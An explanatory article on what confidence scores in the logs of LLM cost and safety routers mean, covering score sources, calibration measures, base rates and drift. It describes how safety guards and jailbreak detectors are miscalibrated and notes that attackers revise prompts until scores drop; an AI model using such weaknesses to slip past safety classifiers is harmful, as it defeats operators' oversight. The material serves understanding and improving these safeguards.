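# Confidence scores in the logs of AI routers: what they reveal about a decision and what they do not

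## What a router is, what it logs and where the score comes from

In software that serves large language models, a router is a classifier or a set of rules that sends each incoming request down one of several paths. One path may lead to a small, cheap model and another to a large, expensive one. Others end in a refusal, a more restricted model or a queue for human review. Organisations use routers because they now run many models with different prices side by side. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the spread in price per token across today's models at about tenfold.

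Many routers also log a decision record for each request, and many of these records contain a confidence score, which is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the classifier attaches to its output. The score looks like a probability, and people often cite it as the reason for the decision. Whether it is either depends first on how the router computed it, and routers use very different methods.

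### Saving money and enforcing rules

A cost router is meant to send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* describes one in the company's gateway, the layer of software between an application and the model providers. The application always calls one model name, and the router picks the actual model. LiteLLM's standard setup has four tiers, SIMPLE, MEDIUM, COMPLEX and REASONING, and the operator (the person who runs the system) decides which models belong in each. A routing mistake sends a hard question to a weak model or an easy question to an expensive one.

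A safety router sorts requests by risk. It may block the ones it flags or send them to a less capable or more restricted model. Engineers call the second option a fallback, and some public chatbots now use it. The typical mistake is a false positive, in which the classifier flags a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller.

Both kinds of router usually turn a score into a choice with a threshold, the score at which the router switches from one path to another. Raising a safety router's threshold lets through more harmless requests, but also more harmful ones. The vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source router that picks models and enforces safety rules, checks for jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of its restrictions). The check outputs a label (benign, injection or jailbreak) and a score. The router blocks the request only if the label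 is not benign and the score reaches the threshold. Liu and colleagues give 0.7 as a possible threshold for a public-facing service and 0.95 for an internal developer tool. With these thresholds, the router would block a request flagged with a score of 0.90 on the public service but let the same request through on the internal tool.

The gating units inside a mixture-of-experts network are also called routers. They send each token to a few of the network's sub-networks, so they work within a single model and are a different subject. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* documentation is about these gating units.

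Suppose a safety router at a fictional company handles one request and logs a score of 0.90, a threshold of 0.80 and the path "restricted model". A reader can confirm that the router followed its rule, since 0.90 is above 0.80. But the entry does not record which event the 0.90 refers to, so the reader cannot conclude from it that the request was 90% likely to be harmful.

### What a real record contains

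Real records are longer than the invented one, but they do not always contain more information about the score. The vLLM Semantic Router is a good first example because its developers have documented each step. The router receives a prompt and returns a decision, but it never carries the traffic. A gateway that works with it, such as agentgateway, controls the path that the request takes (agentgateway, 2026).

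vLLM (2026) sets out the route to that decision as a chain of five stages:

- A *signal* is one piece of evidence about the request, such as a keyword, the language, the length, the subject or signs of a jailbreak. In the paper's formal definition every signal returns two things, a yes-or-no match and a confidence between 0 and 1.
- A *projection* combines signals into a named band, for instance "support_fast" or "support_escalated".
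- A *decision* is a named rule that joins signals or bands with AND, OR and NOT.
- An *algorithm* chooses among the models that the matching decision allows.
- The *model* then answers.

The project's logging plugin, Router Replay, captures what happened along this chain. vLLM published a sample record when it announced the plugin in January 2026:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it records |
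|---|---|---|
| id, timestamp, request_id | identifiers and a time | which request, and when |
| decision | math_route | the named rule that matched |
| category | mathematics | the subject label |
| original_model, selected_model | the same model in both | the model the application asked for and the one it got |
| reasoning_mode | high | how much reasoning effort the router requested |
| signals | keywords "calculate" and "equation"; domain "mathematics"; no embedding match | the checks that matched |
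| request_body | "Calculate 2+2" | the prompt, if the operator has switched capture on |
| response_status, from_cache, streaming | 200, false, false | how the response went out |

(The sample is evidently an illustration. Its prompt does not contain the word "equation", which the record lists as a match.)

This record contains neither a score nor a threshold. An operator can see that the mathematics rule matched on two keywords and a subject label, but can't tell from the empty embedding list whether the request missed the similarity threshold narrowly or by a lot. The announcement suggests using the records to find out whether a similarity threshold was badly set, but the listed fields don't include the numbers needed for that. By default, the plugin keeps only 200 records in memory and leaves out the text of prompts and responses for privacy.

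Later versions record much of this missing information. vLLM Semantic Router's *Projection traces and replay* describes an extra field, the projection trace, and states that the summary scores stored beside it do not show why one option won. The trace lists every contender with its raw score and the winner's margin over the runner-up. It also gives each input's contribution to a weighted total and, for each band, the distance to the nearest threshold. In the invented record that distance would be 0.10, which a reader could calculate without the trace, but in a record that omits the threshold it would be the only indication of how close the decision was.

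The version of the settings is harder to determine. Operators edit the configuration file that holds the thresholds, so an old record is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the file was in force. In its June 2026 release notes, vLLM listed which configuration version was behind a behaviour among the basic questions that an operator must be able to answer. According to a project issue from about six weeks later, reposted by Good First Issue, Router Replay still did not guarantee a lasting model or configuration version on every record.

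LiteLLM's router writes one line of log text for each routing decision. In *Auto Router v2*, a July 2026 post, the company's chief executive, Dholakia, wants operators to be able to find out afterwards why a response cost four times as much today. His first sample line gives the cause as "complexity_scorer", the tier as SIMPLE and the score as -0.150. It then lists two signals, "short (7 tokens)" and "simple (what is)", and the name of the model that got the request.

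The request's spending log stores a fuller version of the line under the name routing_decision. According to LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing*, the company's reference page, this record always holds the chosen model, the cause and a flag for whether the conversation is continuing, plus the tier when the router determined one. Lo's *AutoRouter* describes another field that records the cost of the classification when a language model did it. The record can also hold the score and signals, which a WiLine tutorial extracts with a one-line query.

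The cause is the field to read first because it determines whether the score means anything. A keyword match has no score, and the sample line for a custom plugin shows "n/a". If an operator has pinned each session to its first model, later turns log only the pin, and any score that led to that model belongs to an earlier request. The line for a language-model classifier shows tier COMPLEX and score 1.000. On the complexity scorer's scale, anything above 0.60 belongs in the REASONING tier, so this 1.000 cannot be a reading on that scale. The signal next to it only repeats the label. The 1.000 looks like a placeholder, and averaging the score column over a week of traffic would mix it with real totals.

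What a router logs also depends on its software version. According to LiteLLM's *Auto Router Feature History*, the spending logs have recorded the tier and cause since version 1.96 and the classifier's cost since 1.97. Version 1.103 added probabilities from one outside classifier and estimated success rates from another, and 1.104 added a third classifier's forecast of whether the cheaper model can finish the task. Version 1.103 also records the predicted tier separately from the final one, since other routing rules can override the prediction. This separation is sensible because a log with only the score and the final path would encourage readers to link the two even though they may be unrelated.

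### Where a 0.90 comes from

In the most familiar case a trained classifier ends in a layer that produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. Suppose a jailbreak detector with three classes produces logits of 4.0 for jailbreak and 1.1 each for benign and injection. The exponentials are about 54.6, 3.0 and 3.0, so jailbreak's share is 54.6 out of 60.6, or 0.90. Read as a probability, this is the chance that the input is a "jailbreak", as the people who labelled the training data used that word, given that it belongs to one of the three classes. It does not measure the user's intentions or the harm an answer might do.

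That last condition matters because softmax uses only the differences between logits. A second input with logits of -4.0, -6.9 and -6.9 again gets a jailbreak share of 0.90, even though all three logits are now low, which can be a sign that the input resembles nothing the classifier learned. The shares of the listed classes must add up to 1, even when the input is a corrupted file or a poem in a language missing from the training data. Adding a class for "none of these" helps only to the extent that its training examples cover the strange inputs that later arrive.

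A sigmoid output computes each class's score separately, as $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 2.2 gives 0.90. Since the scores don't have to sum to 1, they can all be high or all be low. The logits of the second input would give 0.018, 0.001 and 0.001, which is a much better description of an input that fits none of the classes. With exactly two classes the distinction disappears, because a two-way softmax is the sigmoid of the difference between the logits.

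The same problem occurs one level higher in the vLLM router, where a "partition" forces a choice among competing signals. In vLLM's example, the signals are two customer-support intents, technical support and account management, with technical support as the default. The partition selects one of them even when a request is about neither. The projection trace does mark the cases where the partition fell back on its default. In the softmax version, it also stores the raw scores next to the normalised ones, so an operator can spot a winner with a high normalised score but a low raw score.

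Some safety routers use a language model as the guard. The guard reads the request along with a written policy and answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the router takes the probability that the guard gave to the token "unsafe" as the score. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) This probability also comes from a softmax, but over the guard's entire vocabulary, and it is the probability that the next token will be "unsafe". One implementation could record the raw probability and another could compare only the two permitted answers, and the log may not show which method was used. If a guard gave 0.45 to "unsafe", 0.05 to "safe" and the remaining half to other tokens, the first method would log 0.45 and the second 0.90. The score also depends on the wording of the policy, so an operator who rewrites it can change the score of a request that hasn't changed.

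A router can also take its confidence score from text written by a language model. Ohara's *Intelligent Model Routing*, the documentation of a small project, describes a router that calls a language model whenever its earlier signals produce a confidence below 0.65. The language model receives a structured summary of the request, not the full content, and returns its decision in JSON, a standard text format for data. If such a reply contains "confidence: 0.90", the model generated that figure as it generates any other text, without any counting or normalising. The probability that the model gave to writing "0.90" is a separate number, which could be 0.3.

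Embedding similarity is even less like a probability. An embedding represents a text as a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The vLLM router compares the request's embedding with those of several reference texts and takes the highest cosine, the standard measure of how closely two directions agree. Liu and colleagues define the signal's confidence as that cosine. A value of 0.90 means an angle of about 26 degrees to the nearest reference text. Cosines can in principle fall to -1, and whether 0.90 counts as close depends on the embedding model. If the model gives most pairs of texts a cosine of 0.85, then 0.90 is only slightly higher than usual.

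A similarity score can even be inverted, so that the wrong category scores higher than the right one. vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) reports on an image signal that placed medical X-rays nearer to the semiconductor references than to the medical ones, with an inversion rate of 82%. The team notes that an inverted classifier is confident in the wrong direction, whereas a weak one usually looks uncertain. A single logged score would not reveal the inversion.

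Liu and colleagues calculate the confidence of a whole decision in the vLLM router as the mean over the conditions that matched. An embedding condition contributes its cosine, while simple rules and two-way classifiers contribute a flat 1.0. A keyword match and a cosine of 0.80 therefore give 0.90, and a second keyword match raises the score to 0.93 even though the cosine is unchanged. The paper also discusses taking the minimum over the conditions joined by AND. For three conditions at 0.95, 0.88 and 0.72, the mean is 0.85 and the minimum 0.72, so the choice of formula alone changes the score by 0.13. Under the production default, neither score explains why a decision was chosen, because when several decisions match, the router picks the one with the highest priority in the configuration, regardless of confidence.

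Cost routers often predict something about the models instead of the request. RouteLLM, an earlier router that chooses between a strong model and a weak one, estimates how often the strong model's answer would be preferred to the weak model's, and uses the strong model if the estimate reaches the threshold. A score of 0.90 here at least refers to a definite event, but it doesn't show whether the weak model's answer would have been wrong, because people may well prefer the better-written of two correct answers.

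Lo's *Introducing AutoRouter Heuristic v2* describes a LiteLLM classifier that directly estimates each tier's chance of success. It uses tables of graded past responses to blend three estimates for each tier, based on all requests, requests of the same type and the most similar requests. When there are few similar requests, the broader estimates dominate. The router then adjusts the results so that no stronger tier scores below a weaker one, and picks the first tier with a predicted success rate of at least 75%. In Lo's worked example, the four estimates start as 0.60, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.91. The correction raises the third to 0.72, and the request goes to the top tier. The corrected estimates add up to 2.95, which is valid because all four tiers could succeed on the same request.

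A high score can have opposite effects in similar products. In RouteLLM, a score of 0.90 sends the request to the expensive model. LiteLLM's "capability" classifier estimates how likely the cheaper model is to finish the whole task, and the router switches to the stronger model when that estimate falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a score of 0.90 therefore keeps the request on the cheaper model.

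LiteLLM's older complexity scorer uses no machine learning. It adds up points for seven features of the prompt, each with a fixed weight: 0.30 for signs of code, 0.25 each for reasoning phrases and technical terms, 0.10 for length, and small weights for the other three. WiLine's explanation of the sample score of -0.150 is that a short prompt scores -1 on length and the words "what is" score -1 on simplicity. With weights of 0.10 and 0.05, the total is -0.15, which is below the first boundary of 0.15 and therefore SIMPLE. If each feature can contribute at most its full weight, a long prompt with full marks for code, reasoning phrases and technical terms scores 0.90. That total is not the probability of any event. The closest event would be the cheap model failing on the prompt, but in LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* the score barely predicted whether the cheap model would do worse, with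 an AUC (a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance) of 0.524.

Point totals also can't be interpreted without knowing the weights. A sample configuration in vLLM's release notes has two inputs, each weighted 0.18, and an "escalated" band that starts at 0.45. If neither input can exceed 1, the total can't exceed 0.36, so no request can reach the band. The sample is only a shortened illustration, but a log from a router configured this way would show every request falling short of escalation, and a reader could easily attribute that to the requests rather than the weights.

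The last source of scores is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while the model processes the request. In the simplest design, the probe takes a weighted sum of these activations and puts it through a sigmoid. An output of 0.90 means that, by the probe's weights, the activations resemble those from training examples labelled as risky. A probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. However, its weights no longer apply once the provider replaces the model.

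The 0.90 in the invented record could come from any of these, and for several of them it can't be read as "90% likely". For the others, that reading is a claim about calibration that someone would have to check against outcomes. Vendors don't always explain what their score means. One software kit documented on Docs.rs, a site that hosts reference pages for programming libraries, includes a confidence field in its audit record and describes it only as "Routing confidence score". LiteLLM, which logs the outside classifier JEV's probabilities along with a confidence, is more careful. It warns on its reference page that these probabilities describe the classifier's choice and don't independently measure whether the choice was correct.

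## When a confidence score can be read as a probability

A router's confidence score can be read as a probability if its classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the decisions scored 0.90 turn out as predicted and other scores match their outcomes equally well. An operator can check this by grouping past decisions by score and finding out how each one turned out. Weather forecasts can be tested the same way, by checking whether it rained on about 90 of the 100 days given a 90% chance of rain.

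### Measuring the gap

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the true class and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence score. In words, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct.

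This definition concerns the confidence in whichever class the classifier picked. Many safety routers log the score for one fixed class instead, usually "harmful". With two classes the conversion is easy, since a harmful score of 0.10 is a confidence of 0.90 in "harmless". But a reader has to know which of the two numbers the field holds. (If a two-class log contains values below 0.5, it must be the score for a fixed class, because the winning class always has at least half.)

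No finite log can test the condition exactly, because few decisions share exactly the same score. The usual workaround is to sort decisions into bins of similar scores and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

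There are $n$ decisions in $M$ bins. Bin $m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them, with accuracy $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}(B_m)$.

For example, a log might hold 1,000 decisions in two bins. The first bin has 400 decisions with a mean confidence of 0.92, and 70% of them are correct, a gap of 0.22. The other 600 have a mean confidence of 0.70, and 65% are correct, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.118. This average is about half the gap in the first bin, which holds the decisions that pass a threshold of 0.80. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and would be 0.22 here.

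ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 75% of the second group were correct instead of 65%. Its scores would now be too low, but its gap would still be 0.05 and the ECE would still be 0.118. If the operator then put all 1,000 decisions into one bin, the two groups' errors would partly cancel. The mean confidence would be 0.788 and the accuracy 0.73, so the ECE would fall to 0.058 without any change to the router.

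Very narrow bins produce the opposite problem. If each bin holds a single decision, the bin's accuracy can only be 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated classifier with scores close to 0.90 would then show a gap of about 0.10 nine times out of ten and about 0.90 the tenth time, giving an ECE of 0.18 when the true value is zero. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared many versions of one image classifier and found that changing the number of bins could change whether the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated.

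The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score also reveals a failure that ECE misses. Suppose a router makes 1,000 decisions, 670 of them correct, and logs 0.67 every time. Its ECE is zero, but the score can't be used to tell correct decisions from incorrect ones. A second router with the same accuracy logs 0.95 for 600 decisions, of which 95% are correct, and 0.25 for the other 400, of which 25% are correct. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.10, compared with 0.22 for the first router.

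However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found it highly correlated with classification error, so a low score may only mean that the classifier is usually right. It is best to report both measures and the number of bins.

### Correcting scores after training

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were more accurate but overconfident, which made calibration a standard concern in deep learning. One 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 0.165 on a benchmark with 100 classes. They argued that once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence. Minderer and colleagues later found that several newer families of image classifiers were both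 accurate and well calibrated, so accurate networks aren't necessarily overconfident.

The 2017 paper is still useful for its remedies, which adjust the scores and leave the network alone. The simplest is temperature scaling:

1. The operator sets aside labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. The software divides every logit by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax.
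3. It tries different values of $T$ and keeps the one that gives the true labels the highest probability overall.
4. The router uses that $T$ for all later requests.

A temperature above 1 moves scores closer to an even split. The jailbreak detector from the previous section had logits of 4.0, 1.1 and 1.1, which gave "jailbreak" a share of 0.90. With $T = 2$, the logits become 2.0, 0.55 and 0.55, and the share falls to 0.68. Changing the temperature never changes the top class, so accuracy stays the same, but the routing can change. With a threshold of 0.80, a score of 0.90 triggers the restricted model and a score of 0.68 does not, so an operator who recalibrates a router also has to reconsider its threshold.

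Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. The software sorts the labelled examples by score and calculates how often the predicted event happened at each level. Suppose the frequencies for raw scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are 50%, 65%, 60% and 72%, with equally many examples at each. The dip from 65% to 60% breaks the assumption, so the software pools those two levels and assigns both the average, 62.5%. It repeats this until no dips remain. The result is a step function that maps each raw score to an observed frequency, so a raw 0.9 becomes 0.72.

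Isotonic regression's step function can correct errors of almost any shape, but with few examples it also fits the noise in them. On the 110-layer classifier, isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.050, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.013 with a single adjustable number. On the text benchmarks, neither method was consistently better.

Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. In a benchmark, splitting one dataset at random can guarantee this, but nothing guarantees it for a router in service.

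### How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that described the vLLM router, made the first broad check of language-model guards in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine open guards on 12 public datasets. As the score, they used the probability of the guard's "safe" or "unsafe" token, after rescaling the two to add up to 1. No guard had an average ECE below 0.11, and WildGuard did best on users' prompts, with 0.144. On one mixed test set, most of the scores from WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, lay between 0.90 and 1.00, far higher than the guards' accuracy justified.

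Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts. On a set of them, WildGuard's ECE rose to 0.349, although its F1 was 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful inputs that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right). ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so it doesn't show which occurred, but the F1 limits how much of the 0.349 can be overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% allows an error rate of at most about 13%, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. For example, if 95% of the decisions in a bin are correct, confidence can exceed accuracy by at most 5 points. Most of the 0.349 must therefore come from correct decisions with scores that were too low, unless the two figures use different definitions of the guard's decision.

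Some of the errors can be traced to the user's prompt. When Liu and colleagues asked the first Llama Guard to judge a blank response, it gave "safe" an average probability of 62% after a harmless prompt and 29% after a harmful one. A score logged for the model's response may therefore largely reflect the prompt.

Recalibration helped less than it had with image classifiers. The team fitted one temperature per guard on a small dataset and applied it to the other datasets. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 0.144 to 0.140, and Llama Guard 3's did not change. Recalibrating with examples from the dataset being tested helped more. With 100 labelled examples from the training half of a dataset, the first Llama Guard's ECE on that dataset fell from 0.286 to 0.199, which is still a large error. The borrowed temperature reduced it to 0.260.

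The most recent comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026), introduced a guard called LLaDA-Guard and tested it against 12 others, including WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Most guards read a text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe. Its unsafe score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, passed through a sigmoid. The team expected this to reduce overconfidence because the score depends on the whole text rather than on one alarming phrase.

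These are the averages over seven benchmarks for four of the guards. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, that each guard correctly passed:

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Alarming but harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 0.088 | 0.085 | 87.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.095 | 0.098 | 94.8% |
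| WildGuard (7B) | 0.109 | 0.104 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.138 | 0.113 | 80.2% |

LLaDA-Guard comes first on both calibration measures, but its lead is less solid than the averages suggest, since its own developers ran the comparison and it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks. Without the prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, its advantage over WildGuard shrinks from 2.2 points of ECE to 1.1. Still, it is rarely far from the best, while the others tend to do badly on at least one benchmark.

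Confident errors are the worst kind for a router, because no sensible threshold will catch them. Lek and colleagues also measured how often each guard was wrong with a confidence above 90%, but they plotted these rates without listing the numbers. LLaDA-Guard has a low rate and a low ECE. Qwen3Guard has a substantially higher rate, although it is the best of all the guards at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. In a separate test with harmless prompts that contain typical prompt-injection phrases, WildGuard flagged one prompt with a confidence of 99.4% and Llama Guard 3 flagged one with 90.5%, so both errors would look like clear-cut decisions in a log.

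The 2024 and 2026 figures can't be used to measure progress over time, because the two teams got different results for the same release of WildGuard. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, one team measured an ECE of 0.338 and the other 0.206. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, they measured 0.198 and 0.080, respectively. Differences in the prompt template, the treatment of long texts, the conversion of token probabilities into scores or the binning could each contribute. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard's published calibration applies to her own installation.

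### Confidence stated in words

The scores discussed so far come from a model's internal probabilities. Some routers, like the small project described in the previous section, ask a language model to state its confidence instead. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three open models to answer mathematics questions and state their confidence in each answer, with ten attempts per question. For both right and wrong answers, the stated scores clustered at a few high values, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5.

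Training can partly correct this. A common approach is reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers minus a Brier penalty, $(c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, its ECE fell, but its AUROC (the ranking measure in which 0.5 is chance) did not improve. The few confidence values it usually stated moved closer to its average accuracy, but they did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. The router that always logs 0.67 has much the same problem. The model's stated confidence also hardly responded to difficulty. Its success rate dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, while its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

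The team explains that reinforcement learning gives feedback only on numbers the model writes. If nearly every answer comes with 0.95, there is almost no chance to reward an appropriate 0.40. They therefore add a round of training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give every answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. They then balance the examples so that each target value appears equally often. With this extra training, both calibration and ranking improved under all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

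The experiments cover mathematics and general reasoning, where a program can check the answer. It is an open question whether a model's written confidence that a request is harmful behaves the same way, though there's little reason to expect better. An operator can look for signs of the problem by counting how often each value occurs in the score column. If most of the scores are 0.90 or 0.95, a logged 0.90 gives very little information about the request.

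### When harmful requests are rare

Even a score that is perfectly calibrated on a test set can be badly wrong in service, because calibration depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Test sets deliberately include many harmful requests. In the datasets that Liu and colleagues used to test prompts, the harmful share ranged from 13% to 100%. LLaDA-Guard's training examples were half safe and half unsafe. A company whose customers mostly ask about invoices may have a base rate of 1% or much less.

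Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are harmful. Among the requests it scores 0.90, nine are harmful for every harmless one. Since the set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a score of 0.90 must be nine times as common among the harmful ones. For example, 9% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless requests might get that score.

Now 10,000 real requests arrive, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. If the requests within each class look the same as in the test, 9 of the harmful requests and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones score 0.90. Only 9 of these 108 requests are harmful, so a score of 0.90 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.08, even though the classifier has not changed.

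In general, the odds that a request is harmful are the odds before looking at the score, multiplied by how much more common the score is among harmful requests. Here that is 1/99 × 9 = 1/11, or one chance in 12. For LLaDA-Guard the correction is particularly simple, because Lek and colleagues derive its probability from the log-likelihood difference $s$ on the explicit assumption that both classes are equally common. For any other base rate $\pi$, Bayes' rule adds one term:

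$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\!\left(s + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. A balanced-set score of 0.90 means $s \approx 2.2$. With $\pi = 0.01$ the extra term is about -4.6, and the result is again 0.08. To be 90% likely to be harmful at this base rate, a request would need a balanced-set score of about 0.999. A log that rounds to two decimals would show that as 1.00, along with everything else above 0.995.

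Real requests in each class often differ from those in the test, so 0.08 can be too low or too high. Benchmark designers like harmless prompts that sound dangerous, whereas most real harmless requests are obviously harmless. If only 0.1% of real harmless requests scored 0.90, there would be about 10 of them alongside the 9 harmful ones, and the probability that a request with that score is harmful would be nearly 50%. Attackers, on the other hand, revise their prompts until the score drops, which makes high scores rarer among harmful requests and lowers the probability. The dependable way to find the true figure is to label a random sample of the operator's own traffic at each score level, which is slow when harmful requests are rare.

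Cost routers have the same problem when a score predicts whether a small model will succeed. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) tested three small models that a router might use to avoid paying for a large one. They averaged 36% correct on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and scored between 55% and 72% on a trivia benchmark. A score calibrated on the first benchmark would probably be too pessimistic on the second.

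### What time does to an old log

The base rate also changes over time. A product launch can bring in thousands of harmless newcomers, and a jailbreak that spreads on social media can multiply the harmful share within a day. Engineers call such changes in traffic drift. After drift, the same score corresponds to a different frequency of harmful requests. A 0.90 from March and a 0.90 from September may stand for different probabilities, and a calibration curve drawn from the whole year's log may be wrong for both months. An auditor interpreting an old entry needs labelled cases from about the same time.

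Unfamiliar inputs are harder to correct for because the classifier can also lose its ability to rank them. Nguyen trained a simplified version of RouteLLM's approach, a classifier that predicts from the wording of a question whether the small model will answer it correctly. Its AUROC averaged 0.662 on the kind of question it had trained on, but fell to 0.546, close to chance, on trivia questions. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of requests ranked by a two-class score.

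A signal from the small model itself performed better. Nguyen averaged the log-probabilities of the words in the model's answer, and this average reached an AUROC of 0.681 on the first benchmark and 0.782 on the trivia questions. The paper uses the formula $\sigma(2\bar{\ell} + 3)$ to turn the average, $\bar{\ell}$, into a score between 0 and 1, so an average of -0.40 gives 0.90. But Nguyen chose the constants only to centre the scale on typical values. Replacing the 3 with a 2 would lower that score to 0.77 without changing how the answers rank. The signal transfers well to new questions, but it can't be read as a probability until someone calibrates it.

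Minderer and colleagues tested image classifiers on blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures. Calibration error generally rose with the severity of the corruption, though more slowly in some newer designs. A log entry doesn't show whether the input was corrupted, so an auditor would have to look at the request itself, which logs often omit for privacy.

A classifier can also be calibrated over all requests but miscalibrated for parts of the traffic. Suppose it gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.90 for being harmful, and 900 of them are harmful. If 800 of the requests are in English and 200 in Swahili, the harmful share could be 94% in English and 74% in Swahili. A check of the total would show perfect calibration at this score, even though 26% of the flagged Swahili requests were harmless, compared with 6% of the English ones.

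The guard studies divide their results by dataset and by the model that wrote a response, so they don't show how large such differences are between groups of people. Their results do suggest that calibration differs between subgroups. WildGuard's ECE was 0.238 on harmless prompts with alarming wording, more than double its average, and some people (pest controllers, nurses, crime novelists) write such prompts regularly. In the jailbreak tests by Liu and colleagues, its ECE was 0.092 for responses from one chatbot and 0.373 for those from another. Each of those groups had only about 60 responses, so part of the difference may be noise, which inflates ECE when bins contain few responses.

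Operators also replace their classifiers, and a newer version isn't necessarily better calibrated on everything. On one set of harmful prompts, the ECE of Llama Guard fell from 0.681 in its first version to 0.303 in the second and 0.088 in the third. On the OpenAI Moderation prompts, it rose from 0.090 to 0.137 and then 0.139. A log that spans both updates contains scores on three different scales, and the entries are comparable only if each one records the version. Running an old request through the current version doesn't show what the old score meant. To establish that, the operator has to keep either the old model or a record of how often its predictions were correct at each score.

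With temperature scaling, the value of $T$ also has to be tracked, because changing it changes the same model's scores. LLaDA-Guard's scores can vary even within a version. It hides a random selection of words, three times per label by default, so a second run on the same text can give a slightly different score unless the operator fixes the random choice.

### A single score

A single case can prove a confidence score wrong only if the score is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose an investigator finds a score of 0.90 for "harmful" in one record and establishes that the request came from a nurse with a legitimate question. The score may still be right, because if the classifier is calibrated, one in ten requests with this score is harmless. A harmful request would not have proved the score right either, since it would also have been consistent with a score of 0.60 or 0.99.

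Calibration is a property of a set of decisions rather than a single one, because it is defined by the share of correct predictions among all those with the same score. The set also has to be fairly large, because the observed share varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 100 labelled decisions a score of 0.90, usually between 84% and 96% of them will be correct.

The nurse's request also belongs to more than one set: all requests with a score of 0.90, all questions about medicines with that score, and all such questions from hospital accounts. Perhaps 90% of the first set is harmful, 40% of the second and 2% of the third. All three figures can be accurate, and the record doesn't determine which one is the probability that this request is harmful. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. More detailed sets describe the case better but contain fewer past examples,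 so at some point the frequency becomes too uncertain to use.

A probability for a single request can still guide the decision about it, just as a 90% chance of rain is a good reason to take an umbrella even though one afternoon can't confirm the forecast. Suppose a human review costs $2 and wrongly blocking a customer costs $30. At a 90% probability of harm, blocking without review has an expected cost of 0.10 × $30 = $3, so review is cheaper. At 95%, the expected cost falls to $1.50, less than the cost of review, so the router should block. Minderer and colleagues use the same reasoning for a classifier that may decline to answer, at a fixed penalty, when its confidence is low.

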